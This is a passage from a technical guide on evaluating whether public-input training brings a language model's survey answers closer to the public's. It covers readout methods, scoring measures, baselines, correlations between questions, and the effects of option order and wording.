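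Centaur-70B shows the reverse pattern. Its developers trained it on people's choices in psychology experiments. It ranked second of 20 models on simulated distributions but last on verbalized ones. Training on human choices can evidently make the spread of a model's answers more human without making the model better at describing people.

### What this means for judging training

A verbalized distribution tests whether a model can estimate the public's opinions. Public-input training may change how the model answers for itself without changing that ability. Suppose the public divides 60–40 on a question. The control model picks the majority answer 98% of the time, and the trained model picks it 75% of the time. Both models estimate a 58–42 split when asked how the public would answer. The distance for default answers is 0.38 for the control model and 0.15 for the trained model, but the verbalized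 distance is 0.02 for both. An evaluator who used only the verbalized distributions would report that the training had no effect.

A model's verbalized score can also improve without any change in how it answers users. If the training data included the percentages of people who supported each statement, the model might learn to repeat those figures but otherwise answer exactly as it did before.

Centaur's results suggest that the two readouts can move in opposite directions. Its simulated answers are much closer to people's than those of Llama 3.3 70B in the table above, but its verbalized answers are further away. Llama 3.3 is a similar model but not the one Centaur's developers started from, so this comparison is uncontrolled and only suggestive.

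An evaluator of training compares two versions of one model, so results from within a single model are more relevant here than comparisons across models. Jang and colleagues looked within a single model and found almost no correlation (0.008) between its error on a question when it described the public and its error when it answered as personas. This suggests that neither readout can replace the other. A result from Huang, Xie and colleagues seems to favor using verbalized distributions as a stand-in. They ranked models by each method, found a correlation of 0.51 between the rankings, and concluded that the two methods largely measure a shared ability. But that correlation is across different models, and more capable models tend to do better at many things.

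A verbalized distribution is also hard to interpret when the prompt doesn't name a population. Liu and colleagues treated such distributions as the models' own opinions. In their results, GPT-5's similarity to Chinese respondents rose from 0.835 to 0.895 when the prompt named China, so the figures it gave without a named country were not its best estimate of Chinese opinion. They may have been its estimate of people in general, or of Americans. The percentages don't show which, or what GPT-5 would say if a user asked it the question.

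Default answers also have a weakness, because tuning of any kind tends to concentrate them on fewer options. Jang and colleagues followed the open model OLMo 2 through its training and measured how far its answers were from distributions it had been told to sample from. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model and rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after three successive stages of tuning. A control model that has had the same amount of tuning keeps this effect out of the comparison.

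### What current closed models allow

Evaluators often can't choose freely among the readouts because many APIs don't return log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested models on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, and got log-probabilities from only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that access has narrowed at the largest companies. Anthropic has never provided log-probabilities for Claude. Google provided them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for Gemini 3.0 Pro or 3.1 Pro. OpenAI returned them for up to 20 tokens with GPT-4.1, none with GPT-5, and up to 5 with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, depending on the settings. With only five tokens, an evaluator can't get a complete readout for a question with six options.

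Whether an OpenAI model returns log-probabilities may depend on reasoning, the text that a model generates for itself before it replies. An error message posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI also lists a setting without reasoning for GPT-6.1 Terra. If the earlier rule still applies, log-probabilities are unavailable for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

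Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, is even more restrictive. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the model sets how much it reasons, and users cannot disable this or write the opening of its reply, which would be another way to force a letter. The temperature must also stay at 1, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* model card, but that is the right value for repeated sampling. An evaluator can still use repeated sampling, a written sequence or a verbalized distribution.

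Reasoning would complicate the log-probability readout even if companies allowed it. By the time a model has written an argument for option A, the probability of "A" may be close to 1, while another run might have produced an argument for B. The model's real answer distribution is an average over everything it might write first:

P(A) = Σ P(r) · P(A | r)

where r stands for each possible piece of reasoning. One run shows P(A | r) for a single r. Repeated sampling covers the variation between runs, so it is the best way to measure the default answers of a model that reasons before it replies.

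These limits matter less to a developer, who has full access to the trained model and the control model. Outsiders have the same access to open models. An outsider studying a closed model can rarely get the control model at all, so missing log-probabilities are only part of the problem.

### Matching the readout to the claim

Log-probabilities are the most sensitive way to show that training changed a model. Jang and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o's top answer was more than e^14 times as probable as the next, or over a million to one. Suppose training cut a ratio of e^14 to e^7, about 1,100 to one. The top answer's probability would still be 99.9%, so 100 samples would probably all be the same and the survey score would hardly move. The logarithm of the ratio would fall from 14 to 7, revealing a large change inside the model. Almost no user would notice that change, though, so it supports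 only the claim that the training had some effect.

To test a claim that the model moved toward the public's opinions, the evaluator should measure its default answers under the settings that users get. Either log-probabilities or repeated sampling will work for a model that replies immediately, but a model that reasons first requires repeated sampling, with enough responses to detect a change of the expected size. A verbalized distribution for a named public is also useful for checking whether the model became better at estimating that public's views. It becomes the main evidence only when the developer wants a model that predicts survey results. None of the four readouts can establish that a model behaves as the public asked.

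The evaluator must use the same readout for the trained model and the control. Reading GPT-4 once by log-probability and once by verbalized distribution would produce an apparent gain of 0.32 without any training. Running two readouts on both models is worthwhile if the budget allows. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) used two readouts, asking the same Claude and Llama models for single answers and for percentages. Training changed how the model responds if only the single answers shift, or what it can report about people if only the percentages shift.

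## Computing the score and knowing what a good one is

The evaluator computes a score from the difference between the public's answer distribution and the model's. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA use different formulas, and the same answers can score 0.80 with one and 0.68 with the other. To interpret either score, the evaluator needs to know what an answerer with no knowledge of the public would get.

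### Four measures and one question

Suppose a question has four options, from A ("a great deal") to D ("not at all"). Of the public, 40% choose A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D, while the model gives these options probabilities of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%.

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA score on the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least work that would turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the answers by one option counts as 1. Evaluators can calculate it from running totals. If F(k) is the share of answers on the first k of N options, then

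W = |F_M(1) − F_H(1)| + |F_M(2) − F_H(2)| + … + |F_M(N−1) − F_H(N−1)|

where M is the model and H the human population. The public's running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model's are 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The differences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 0.6. The largest possible distance is N − 1, which would occur if everyone chose A and the model always chose D. The score for one question is therefore

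OpinionQA score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

which comes to 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.80. The representativeness score is the average of this figure over all the questions.

For GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q predicts answers that actually follow P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

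The sum runs over the options y. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares both the public and the model with R, the distribution halfway between them:

GlobalOpinionQA score = 1 − √(½ KL(P_H‖R) + ½ KL(P_M‖R))

In the example, R is 55, 25, 15 and 5%. With logarithms to base 2, the two divergences are 0.078 and 0.121. Their average is 0.099, and the square root of that is about 0.315, so the score is about 0.68. This score is also averaged over questions.

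Some researchers report only total variation or only the KL divergence. Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, and here it is 0.30. The KL divergence of the model from the public is infinite, because the model gives D zero probability and 10% of people chose it. The table adds four other answer distributions for the same question.

| Answerer | A / B / C / D (%) | OpinionQA score | GlobalOpinionQA score | Total variation | KL divergence |
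|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 70 / 20 / 10 / 0 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.30 | infinite |
| Uniform | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Always A | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.60 | infinite |
| Always B | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.70 | infinite |
| Another group of people | 50 / 30 / 15 / 5 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The model ranks all four options correctly by popularity. The uniform answerer uses no information about the public, yet it scores better on every measure because the model assigns too much probability to A.

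### What each measure ignores

Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and KL all ignore the order of the options, so Santurkar and colleagues chose a measure that accounts for it. Suppose a question has four options, ranging from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount", the next option, is nearly right, while one that always answers "not at all" is as wrong as it can be. Both have a total variation distance of 1, but their OpinionQA scores are 0.67 and 0.

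The Wasserstein distance assumes that the answers have an order and that every step between them is equal. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) found that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets have a clear order. One question asks whether men or women in high political office are better at being honest, and offers "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference". If these are numbered from 1 to 3, "no difference" is further from "men are better" than "women are better" is. Santurkar and colleagues moved a hedging last option to the middle of the scale in cases like this, but that doesn't help with a list of, say, four possible causes of a problem, which have no order. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) used the Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total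 variation for the rest. The two measures are consistent, because the Wasserstein distance equals total variation when all different answers are treated as equally far apart.

Jensen–Shannon is also sensitive to rare answers. Suppose one model answers the example question 30, 40, 20 and 10%, and another answers 40, 30, 30 and 0%. Each misplaces a tenth of the answers, and both score 0.97 on the OpinionQA measure. On the GlobalOpinionQA measure, the first scores 0.90, but the second scores only 0.76 because it never chooses D. Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that this sensitivity can exaggerate differences, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model ever gives minority answers might prefer Jensen–Shannon.

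KL takes the same tendency to an extreme, since a single answer that people choose but the model gives zero probability makes the average over a thousand questions infinite. Evaluators can avoid this by giving every option a small probability, but the result then depends on how small. If the model gave D 1% of its probability, taken from C, the divergence would be 0.42, and at 0.1% it would be 0.72. The result also depends on the direction. KL(P_M‖P_H) is 0.35 for the original model, rather than infinite, because people choose every option that the model chooses. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to minimize the other direction, KL(P_H‖P_M), because it penalizes a model for giving little probability to answers that many people choose.

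Scores from different papers may not be comparable even if they name the same measure. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the model's GlobalOpinionQA score rises from 0.68 to 0.74. Some papers, including *When Synthetic Users Fail*, report the Jensen–Shannon divergence itself rather than its square root. One minus the divergence would be 0.90 for the model and 0.96 for the uniform answerer, so both would look excellent. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts on security surveys and found high agreement by a Jensen–Shannon measure. Scoring the same answers with a measure based on the chi-square statistic sharply lowered most models' agreement with the experts.

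### The uniform baseline

The OpinionQA score nominally runs from 0 to 1, but on most questions the lowest possible score is well above 0. On the example question it is 0.33, which an answerer gets by always choosing D. A score of 0.80 is therefore worse than it sounds, and the uniform answerer's 0.83 is a more useful baseline than 0.

Suh and colleagues calculated this baseline on about 500 contentious OpinionQA questions, averaging over 22 groups of Americans. The uniform answerer's distance was 0.178, a score of about 0.82. They then prompted four open models to answer as each group, using three styles of prompt. Five of the 12 combinations of model and prompt did worse than the uniform answerer, and the best, which used Llama 3 70B, had a distance of 0.138.

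This casts doubt on some of the scores in the original OpinionQA paper. Of the nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, ada scored highest with every income group and every political group from very conservative to very liberal. It was OpenAI's smallest base model and surely not the best source of information about American opinion. Its scores with the political groups ran from 0.79 to 0.82, about what uniform answers might get, and base models tend toward uniform answers. The two papers used different sets of questions, so this comparison is only approximate.

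One way to make the baseline visible is to build it into the score. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and scored models with

S = 100 × (1 − TV(model) / TV(uniform))

where TV is the total variation distance from the human answers. A perfect match gets 100 and a uniform answerer gets 0. The model in the example would get 100 × (1 − 0.30/0.20) = −50. The formula breaks down if people's own answers are uniform, because it then divides by zero, so Hu and colleagues divided by the uniform answerer's average distance over the whole dataset. Of the 45 models they tested, ten scored below 0. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 40.8, so it removed about 40% of the uniform answerer's error.

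Even when a model scores higher than the uniform answerer, its score may come from being less certain. Averaging the example model's probabilities equally with uniform ones gives 47.5, 22.5, 17.5 and 12.5%. This raises the OpinionQA score from 0.80 to 0.97, although the averaging uses no information about the public. Jo found the same effect when he adjusted how flat a real model's probabilities were.

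This suggests comparing the model trained on public input with a flattened copy of the control model, a baseline that papers seldom report. The evaluator would use half of the questions to choose the amount of flattening that brings the control closest to the public, then compare the two models on the other half. If the trained model scores no higher than the flattened control, its improvement could come entirely from reduced certainty.

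### Single-answer baselines

On a question where most people agree, the uniform answerer is easy to beat. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, had models answer an unpublished Korean survey from 2010 about buying instant noodles under 12 different promotions. One item asked whether the person would buy any of three brands, and nearly everyone said yes. The uniform answerer's average Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers was 0.209. GPT-5.2's was only 0.024, but four of the models got 0.025 by saying yes every time.

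An evaluator should therefore also score an answerer that always gives the public's most popular answer. This baseline is weak on divided questions, as the "always A" row of the table shows. Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism, a method that combines several models trained on the writing of different communities. It reduced the error rate for picking a group's most popular answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its distance from the full distributions was 0.285, far worse than the uniform answerer's 0.178. The method would have looked like an improvement in a study that reported only how often a model picks the right top answer.

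Always giving the most popular answer can score worse than always giving a different one. In the table, "always B" scores better than "always A" on the OpinionQA measure but worse on the GlobalOpinionQA score and on total variation. B is the median answer, the one the middle person would give if everyone lined up from A to D, and the median always has the smallest Wasserstein distance of any single answer. Evaluators who use the OpinionQA score should check both the most popular answer and the median.

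These baselines also have to come from the same questions as the model's score. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's Wasserstein distance from people grew as people's answers became more varied. If an evaluator replaces questions most people agree on with questions that divide them, a model's score can rise or fall by several points, and the uniform and majority baselines will shift in opposite directions.

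### Comparisons with people

Even a second sample of the same public would not score exactly 1, because surveys contain sampling noise. Suh and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing new samples from the original respondents and measuring their distance from the full group. The average distance was 0.031, and the same method gave 0.013 for people aged 65 and over and 0.043 for people who had not finished high school. No model can reliably do better than the 0.031 average, so the useful range on their questions runs from there up to 0.178, the distance for answers spread evenly across the options.

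With a floor as well as a starting point, an evaluator can express the effect of training as the share of the avoidable error that it removed:

share of gap closed = (D_control − D_trained) / (D_control − D_floor)

Suh and colleagues used this formula with the prompted model in place of the control. They trained Llama 2 7B on American groups' answers to 3,229 other survey questions. The model's distance fell from 0.173 to 0.106, which closed (0.173 − 0.106) / (0.173 − 0.031), or about 47%, of the gap. They trained the model directly to match survey answers, so training on public input would probably close much less of the gap.

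Sampling noise makes a model look like a worse match for small groups than it is, because random errors in the human figures usually add to the distance. Czolgowski and Iyasele, whose groups had as few as 15 respondents, allowed for this when they looked for the groups their models matched worst. They resampled each group's answers 1,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for the distance, then ranked the groups by the lower end of the interval so that a tiny group would not rank among the worst because of one unusual result.

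The model can also be compared with other groups of people, as in the last row of the table. If a second group scores 0.92 with the public and the model scores 0.80, the model is further from the public than that group is. Santurkar and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The choice of groups matters because almost any model can look good next to two groups that disagree sharply.

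Before concluding that a steered model captures a group's views, the evaluator should check that it matches the group's answers better than the national figures do. For a model asked to answer as older Americans would, the baseline is the answer distribution of all Americans. Moon and colleagues calculated a similar baseline by pooling people's answers across all 12 promotions. For the number of packs people would buy, the baseline's average Wasserstein distance from the answers to each promotion was 0.641 packs. The closest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was at 1.467, even though its averages tracked people's fairly well across promotions. The models did better on which brand people would choose, where several beat every baseline.

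### Close to people, or closer to some than to others

A representativeness score measures how close a model is to one population. Many claims about political bias are instead about how much closer the model is to one group than to another. Suppose the public is half liberal and half conservative, and 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives answer yes to a yes-or-no question. With two options, the OpinionQA score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's share of yes answers and the population's.

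| Model says yes | Score with public | Score with liberals | Score with conservatives | Contrast (liberals minus conservatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |

A model could go from matching conservatives perfectly to matching liberals perfectly and score 0.7 with the public both times. The contrast would show that change but not the next one, from 80% to 100%, which takes the model further from both groups.

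The same thing happens with real scores. In Santurkar and colleagues' results, ada scored 0.811 with very conservative people and 0.791 with very liberal people. The later, tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.711. The contrast moved from 0.020 in favor of conservatives to 0.050 in favor of liberals, so text-davinci-003 can fairly be called the more liberal of the two. But ada was closer to very liberal people than text-davinci-003 was, so it would be a mistake to read "aligned with liberals" as "represents liberals well."

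Contrasts also need a uniform baseline, because a uniform answerer appears to lean toward whichever group's answers are spread most evenly, as Mongolians' are. This may explain Ada's slight lean toward conservatives. Making a model's answers more even also moves its contrast toward the uniform answerer's, which could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

Under steering, the contrast shows whether a model has the differences between groups right. *When Synthetic Users Fail* measured these differences with η², the proportion of the variation in answers that group membership accounts for. It runs from 0, if the groups answer alike, to 1, if membership settles the answer. The paper subtracts the human value from the model's:

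Δη² = η²(model) − η²(human)

A positive result means that the model exaggerates the differences. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out percentages for US survey questions, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the public was only 0.017, a very close match overall, but its median Δη² was still +0.104. In the paper's most extreme case, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to about 67% in a model's simulated answers.

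Suh and colleagues also used a prompt to steer a model toward one level of education, then measured how far its answers were from those of people at every level. If steering works, the model's answers should be closest to those of the group named in the prompt, and the distance from other groups should grow as their schooling becomes more different. Llama 2 7B showed this pattern only after the survey training. The same check would help an evaluator find out whether public-input training taught a model about particular groups or only made its answers more human in general.

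Developers should decide in advance which of these results they are claiming. A smaller contrast is the right evidence that public input made a model less partisan, but only the level can support a claim that the model now represents the public better.

### What question-by-question scores miss

All of these scores are computed one question at a time and then averaged. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people support higher taxes, 50 support more public spending, and 45 support both. A model that supports each policy in half its conversations gets a perfect score on both questions. But if its two answers are unrelated, it will support more spending and oppose higher taxes in 25 of every 100 conversations, a combination of views that only 5 of every 100 people hold.

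In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measured this kind of mismatch. He gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each conversation covered the whole questionnaire and counted as one respondent. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across conversations for the models and across people for the survey. His self-correlation distance is the overall size of the difference between the two sets.

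For comparison, he calculated two measures separately for each question, the KL divergence and the mean squared difference. The mean squared difference rescales answers to run from 0 to 1, then squares the gap between the model's average answer and the public's. It doesn't account for the spread of answers. If half of a population chose 1 on a ten-point scale and half chose 10, a model that alternated between 5 and 6 would count as a perfect match.

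The table gives distances from American respondents for two of the models and for people in two other countries. The two models reasoned before each answer. The KL figures for people depend on the direction of the comparison.

| | Mean squared difference | KL divergence | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| People in the UK | 0.009 | 0.07–0.15 | 0.79 |
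| People in Iran | 0.046 | 0.34–0.41 | 0.95 |

Compared one question at a time, Mistral's answers were closer to Americans' answers than Iranians' were, and about as close as Czech answers were to British ones. But the correlations between its answers were much further from the American correlations than those of any other country in the study. Llama 3 did worse than Mistral on both of the ordinary measures and better on correlations. Mistral's answers were too consistent with each other. Libovický gives the overall strength of the correlations as 2.80 for Mistral and 1.66 for Americans, so one of Mistral's answers predicted its others far better than one person's answer predicts the rest of theirs. Part of this may come from the set-up, because a model that can see its earlier answers may produce later ones that match them. People taking a long survey also remember earlier answers, but they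 probably don't remember all 143.

How the models generated their answers mattered as much as which model was used. Mistral's mean squared difference was 0.022 with sampling but 0.188 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The largest difference between two countries, Germany and Iran, was only 0.069. Greedy decoding gave all four models a worse mean squared difference when they answered in English, with or without reasoning.

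The two ordinary measures could also disagree about which setting was better. When Llama 3 gave numbers without reasoning, sampling reduced the mean squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but raised the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. Across all settings, languages and countries, the correlation between the two measures was 0.28 for Llama 3 and 0.83 for Mistral. It is important to choose the measure before seeing the results, because an evaluator who tries several could report only the most favorable one. Libovický also found that the mean squared difference needs about 100 samples to settle and the KL divergence needs several hundred. Most of the earlier sampling-based studies he reviewed used between one and ten samples.

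Williams and colleagues tested whether a method that improves the shares also improves the correlations. They compared two ways of getting Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to answer as ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. In persona prompting, they told the model to answer as a member of the group. The other method used OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 with separate add-ons trained on Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. Each model gave 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions.

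Fine-tuning matched the shares more closely than persona prompting did. OpinionGPT's average distance from people was 0.198, against 0.219 for persona prompting, and it did better for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then compared correlations across groups. These show, for example, whether groups that put more weight on religion also put more on obedience, but not whether the same individuals do. The researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of ordered questions and checked how closely the pattern in the models' answers matched the pattern in people's, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

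| | Between questions | Between topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Shuffled human answers | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Persona prompting did slightly better, but both methods failed compared with the last row. The ranking also depends on the measure. Measured by the typical error in each correlation, OpinionGPT was a little better between questions (0.638 against 0.679) and worse between topics. The safest conclusion is that better shares didn't bring better correlations. Williams and colleagues suggest that the separate add-ons may have let the simulated groups diverge, while persona prompting used one model for all ten.

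Even the win on shares was small compared with the effect of temperature, a routine setting. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 cut OpinionGPT's distance from 0.223 to 0.192, a bigger change than the gap between the two methods at any temperature tested. OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than people's do, while answers from persona prompting varied less. When prompted to play a liberal, the model gave the same answer all 500 times to 17 of the questions.

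Both studies used small models that are now old, so their figures are weak evidence about current ones. The problem they found doesn't depend on the model, because a score averaged over separate questions contains no information about how the answers correlate. An evaluator can ignore these correlations if the developer claims only that public-input training moved the model's default answers toward the public's, question by question. If the developer claims that the trained model reflects how the public thinks, or could stand in for a sample of the public, the evaluator would have to give the trained model and the control the full questionnaire in one conversation, repeat this a few hundred times, and check whether training brought the correlations closer to those in people's answers.

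## Testing whether option order and wording drive the result

Reordering a survey question's options doesn't change what the question means, so if the model's answers change, its score depends partly on the question's format. People are sensitive to option order too, but format effects in models can be as large as the differences between populations that evaluators want to measure.

### Bias toward the letter A

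Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey. The questions ask for personal facts, such as sex, health insurance and income. A model has none of these, but the questions are still useful for testing the method because its answers can be compared with those of about 3.2 million people. People's answers also divide much more evenly on some questions than on others. Men and women are each close to half the population, while most people answer no when asked if they have given birth in the past year.

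The researchers used the log-probability readout and the same style of prompt as OpinionQA. They measured how evenly each model spread its answers with normalized entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) · log p(y) / log k

Here p(y) is the share of answers on option y, and k is the number of options. H is 1 if the answers are spread evenly across the options and 0 if they all fall on one. For each base model, H was about the same for the question on sex as for the one on giving birth. H depended mainly on model size, with larger models spreading their answers more evenly.

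To find out why, the researchers asked each question with its options in every possible order, up to a limit of 5,000 orders (50 for OpenAI's models, to save money). The labels stayed in alphabetical order, so "male" was sometimes A and sometimes B. They then calculated

A-bias = P(the model picks A) − 1/k

where the probability is an average over all the orders. A model that responds only to the content of the options picks A with probability 1/k, so its A-bias is 0. A model that always picks A on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.5. All the models had substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to pick A whatever it stood for. Tuned models were about as biased as base models. In the Census Bureau's order, GPT-2 could seem to represent a population made up mostly of men, and in the reverse order one made up mostly of women.

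A second experiment shuffled the option letters and their positions independently to separate their effects. Both affected the answers, but the letter usually had more influence. The researchers suspected that models favor "A" because it so often begins an English sentence. They replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, and small models then favored "I". Using labels that are about equally common in English, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the bias toward particular letters but increased the bias toward particular positions, so changing the labels is not enough to solve the problem.

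### What remains after averaging over orders

Averaging a model's answers over every order of the options gives each option each label equally often, which cancels out ordering and labeling bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this average the adjusted response. For base models, it was close to uniform on every question regardless of size, so the differences between their original answers had come almost entirely from that bias.

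Tuned models' adjusted answers varied more from question to question, but they were generally no closer to the census. Tuning did tend to bring answers closer in models with more than 70 billion parameters, but even these models' answers were, on average, closer to uniform answers than to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform answers on only 6 of the 25 questions.

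When a model's answers are spread almost evenly across the options, it seems to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, as with Mongolia. Suppose 60% of one group and 90% of another answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and a model always picks whichever option comes first. The table gives the model's OpinionQA scores.

| | Group with 60% yes | Group with 90% yes |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" listed first | 0.6 | 0.9 |
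| "No" listed first | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Answers averaged over both orders | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The averaged answers are 50–50, so the model appears to represent the more divided group, although it used no information about either group. Its score with that group is also higher than it was with either order alone. Averaging removes order bias but does not give the model any opinions, so the evaluator still has to compare the averaged score with the uniform baseline.

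Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their analysis on the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, leaving out OpenAI's models because of the cost. They again found that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to represent it. This accounts for several of the original OpinionQA results. Base models had best matched people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, whose answers are the most evenly spread among the income, ideology and religion groups. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models matched poorly, have the least evenly spread answers among the age and marital status groups.

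The explanation works less well for large tuned models. Llama 2 70B Chat and two tuned Llama 3 models did not follow the pattern before results were averaged over option orders. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal lean of OpenAI's tuned models could also be an artifact, but Santurkar and colleagues' results with shuffled options are evidence against this. Shuffling each question's options increased text-davinci-003's contrast in favor of very liberal over very conservative people from 0.050 to 0.064. If the order is random, a bias toward option A should not favor liberal answers across 1,498 questions. The lean was probably real, even though evenness explains much of how base models ranked the groups.

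More recent evidence also suggests that tuned models do more than give uniform answers, at least when an evaluator asks them to predict a population's answers. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on SimBench, where uniform answers score 0. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more evenly spread across the options, and above a normalized entropy of about 0.8, tuning lowered the score. But the researchers used token probabilities for base models and written percentages for tuned ones, so some of the difference may come from how they measured the answers. The results are also weak evidence about the answers models give by default.

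### Format changes larger than the differences between countries

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the effects of question format with differences between human populations. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions, each with a four-point scale and answers from the same 15 countries. Without changing the questions' meaning, they reversed the scale, so that 1 stood for "not at all important" instead of "very important", and varied whether models answered with an option's number or its full text.

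With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Changing the format often shifted answers by more than that. An evaluator who tested only one format could therefore conclude that a model was closest to one country when another format would have placed it closest to a different one.

These shifts are probably larger than the shifts in the model's full answer distribution. Khan and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so they recorded only the model's top answer. Suppose a model gives two neighboring options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and a new layout swaps the two figures. The recorded answer would move by a third of the scale, but the probability of each option would change by only 2 percentage points. The finding applies most directly to evaluations that record a single answer per question.

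Khan and colleagues also had the models judge pairs of job application letters written to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six pairs of values. An evaluator should therefore use the same reasoning settings for the trained model and the control.

Prompt format seems to affect answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of factual questions with three sets about beliefs and values, including the World Values Survey. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produced a model's most common answer to a question, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed.

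| What changed | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and capitals | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Across all the changes, consistency averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief questions. A model's consistency on a knowledge test is therefore weak evidence that its survey answers are consistent.

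The figures for option order look too low. A model that can answer a factual question correctly should pick the right option wherever it appears, so 0.485 is surprising. Kamal and colleagues don't say which versions of the models they used, and small models may explain the low figures. Some comparisons may also have matched the answer letters instead of the options they stood for, which would make a perfectly consistent model look inconsistent. Order also has a large effect in other studies, but these figures are a poor estimate of its size.

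### Which findings hold for newer models

Researchers have repeatedly found order and label effects since 2023, though they disagree about the direction. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 World Values Survey questions in original and altered forms, 25 times each. All nine favored the last option. When the researchers reversed the list, moving the first option to the end, Llama 3.1 8B chose that option more than 20 times as often. The other eight models chose it 5% to 189% more often.

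A model could favor both the label A and the last position, because the two studies that found these biases changed different things. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues moved the options while the letters stayed in place. In the example from Rupprecht and colleagues, each option kept its number when it moved, so "very important" was still 1 at the bottom of the list. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treats the size of the bias as well established but its direction as disputed. It concludes that changing the order of the options is the only workable remedy for models that return just text through a company's API.

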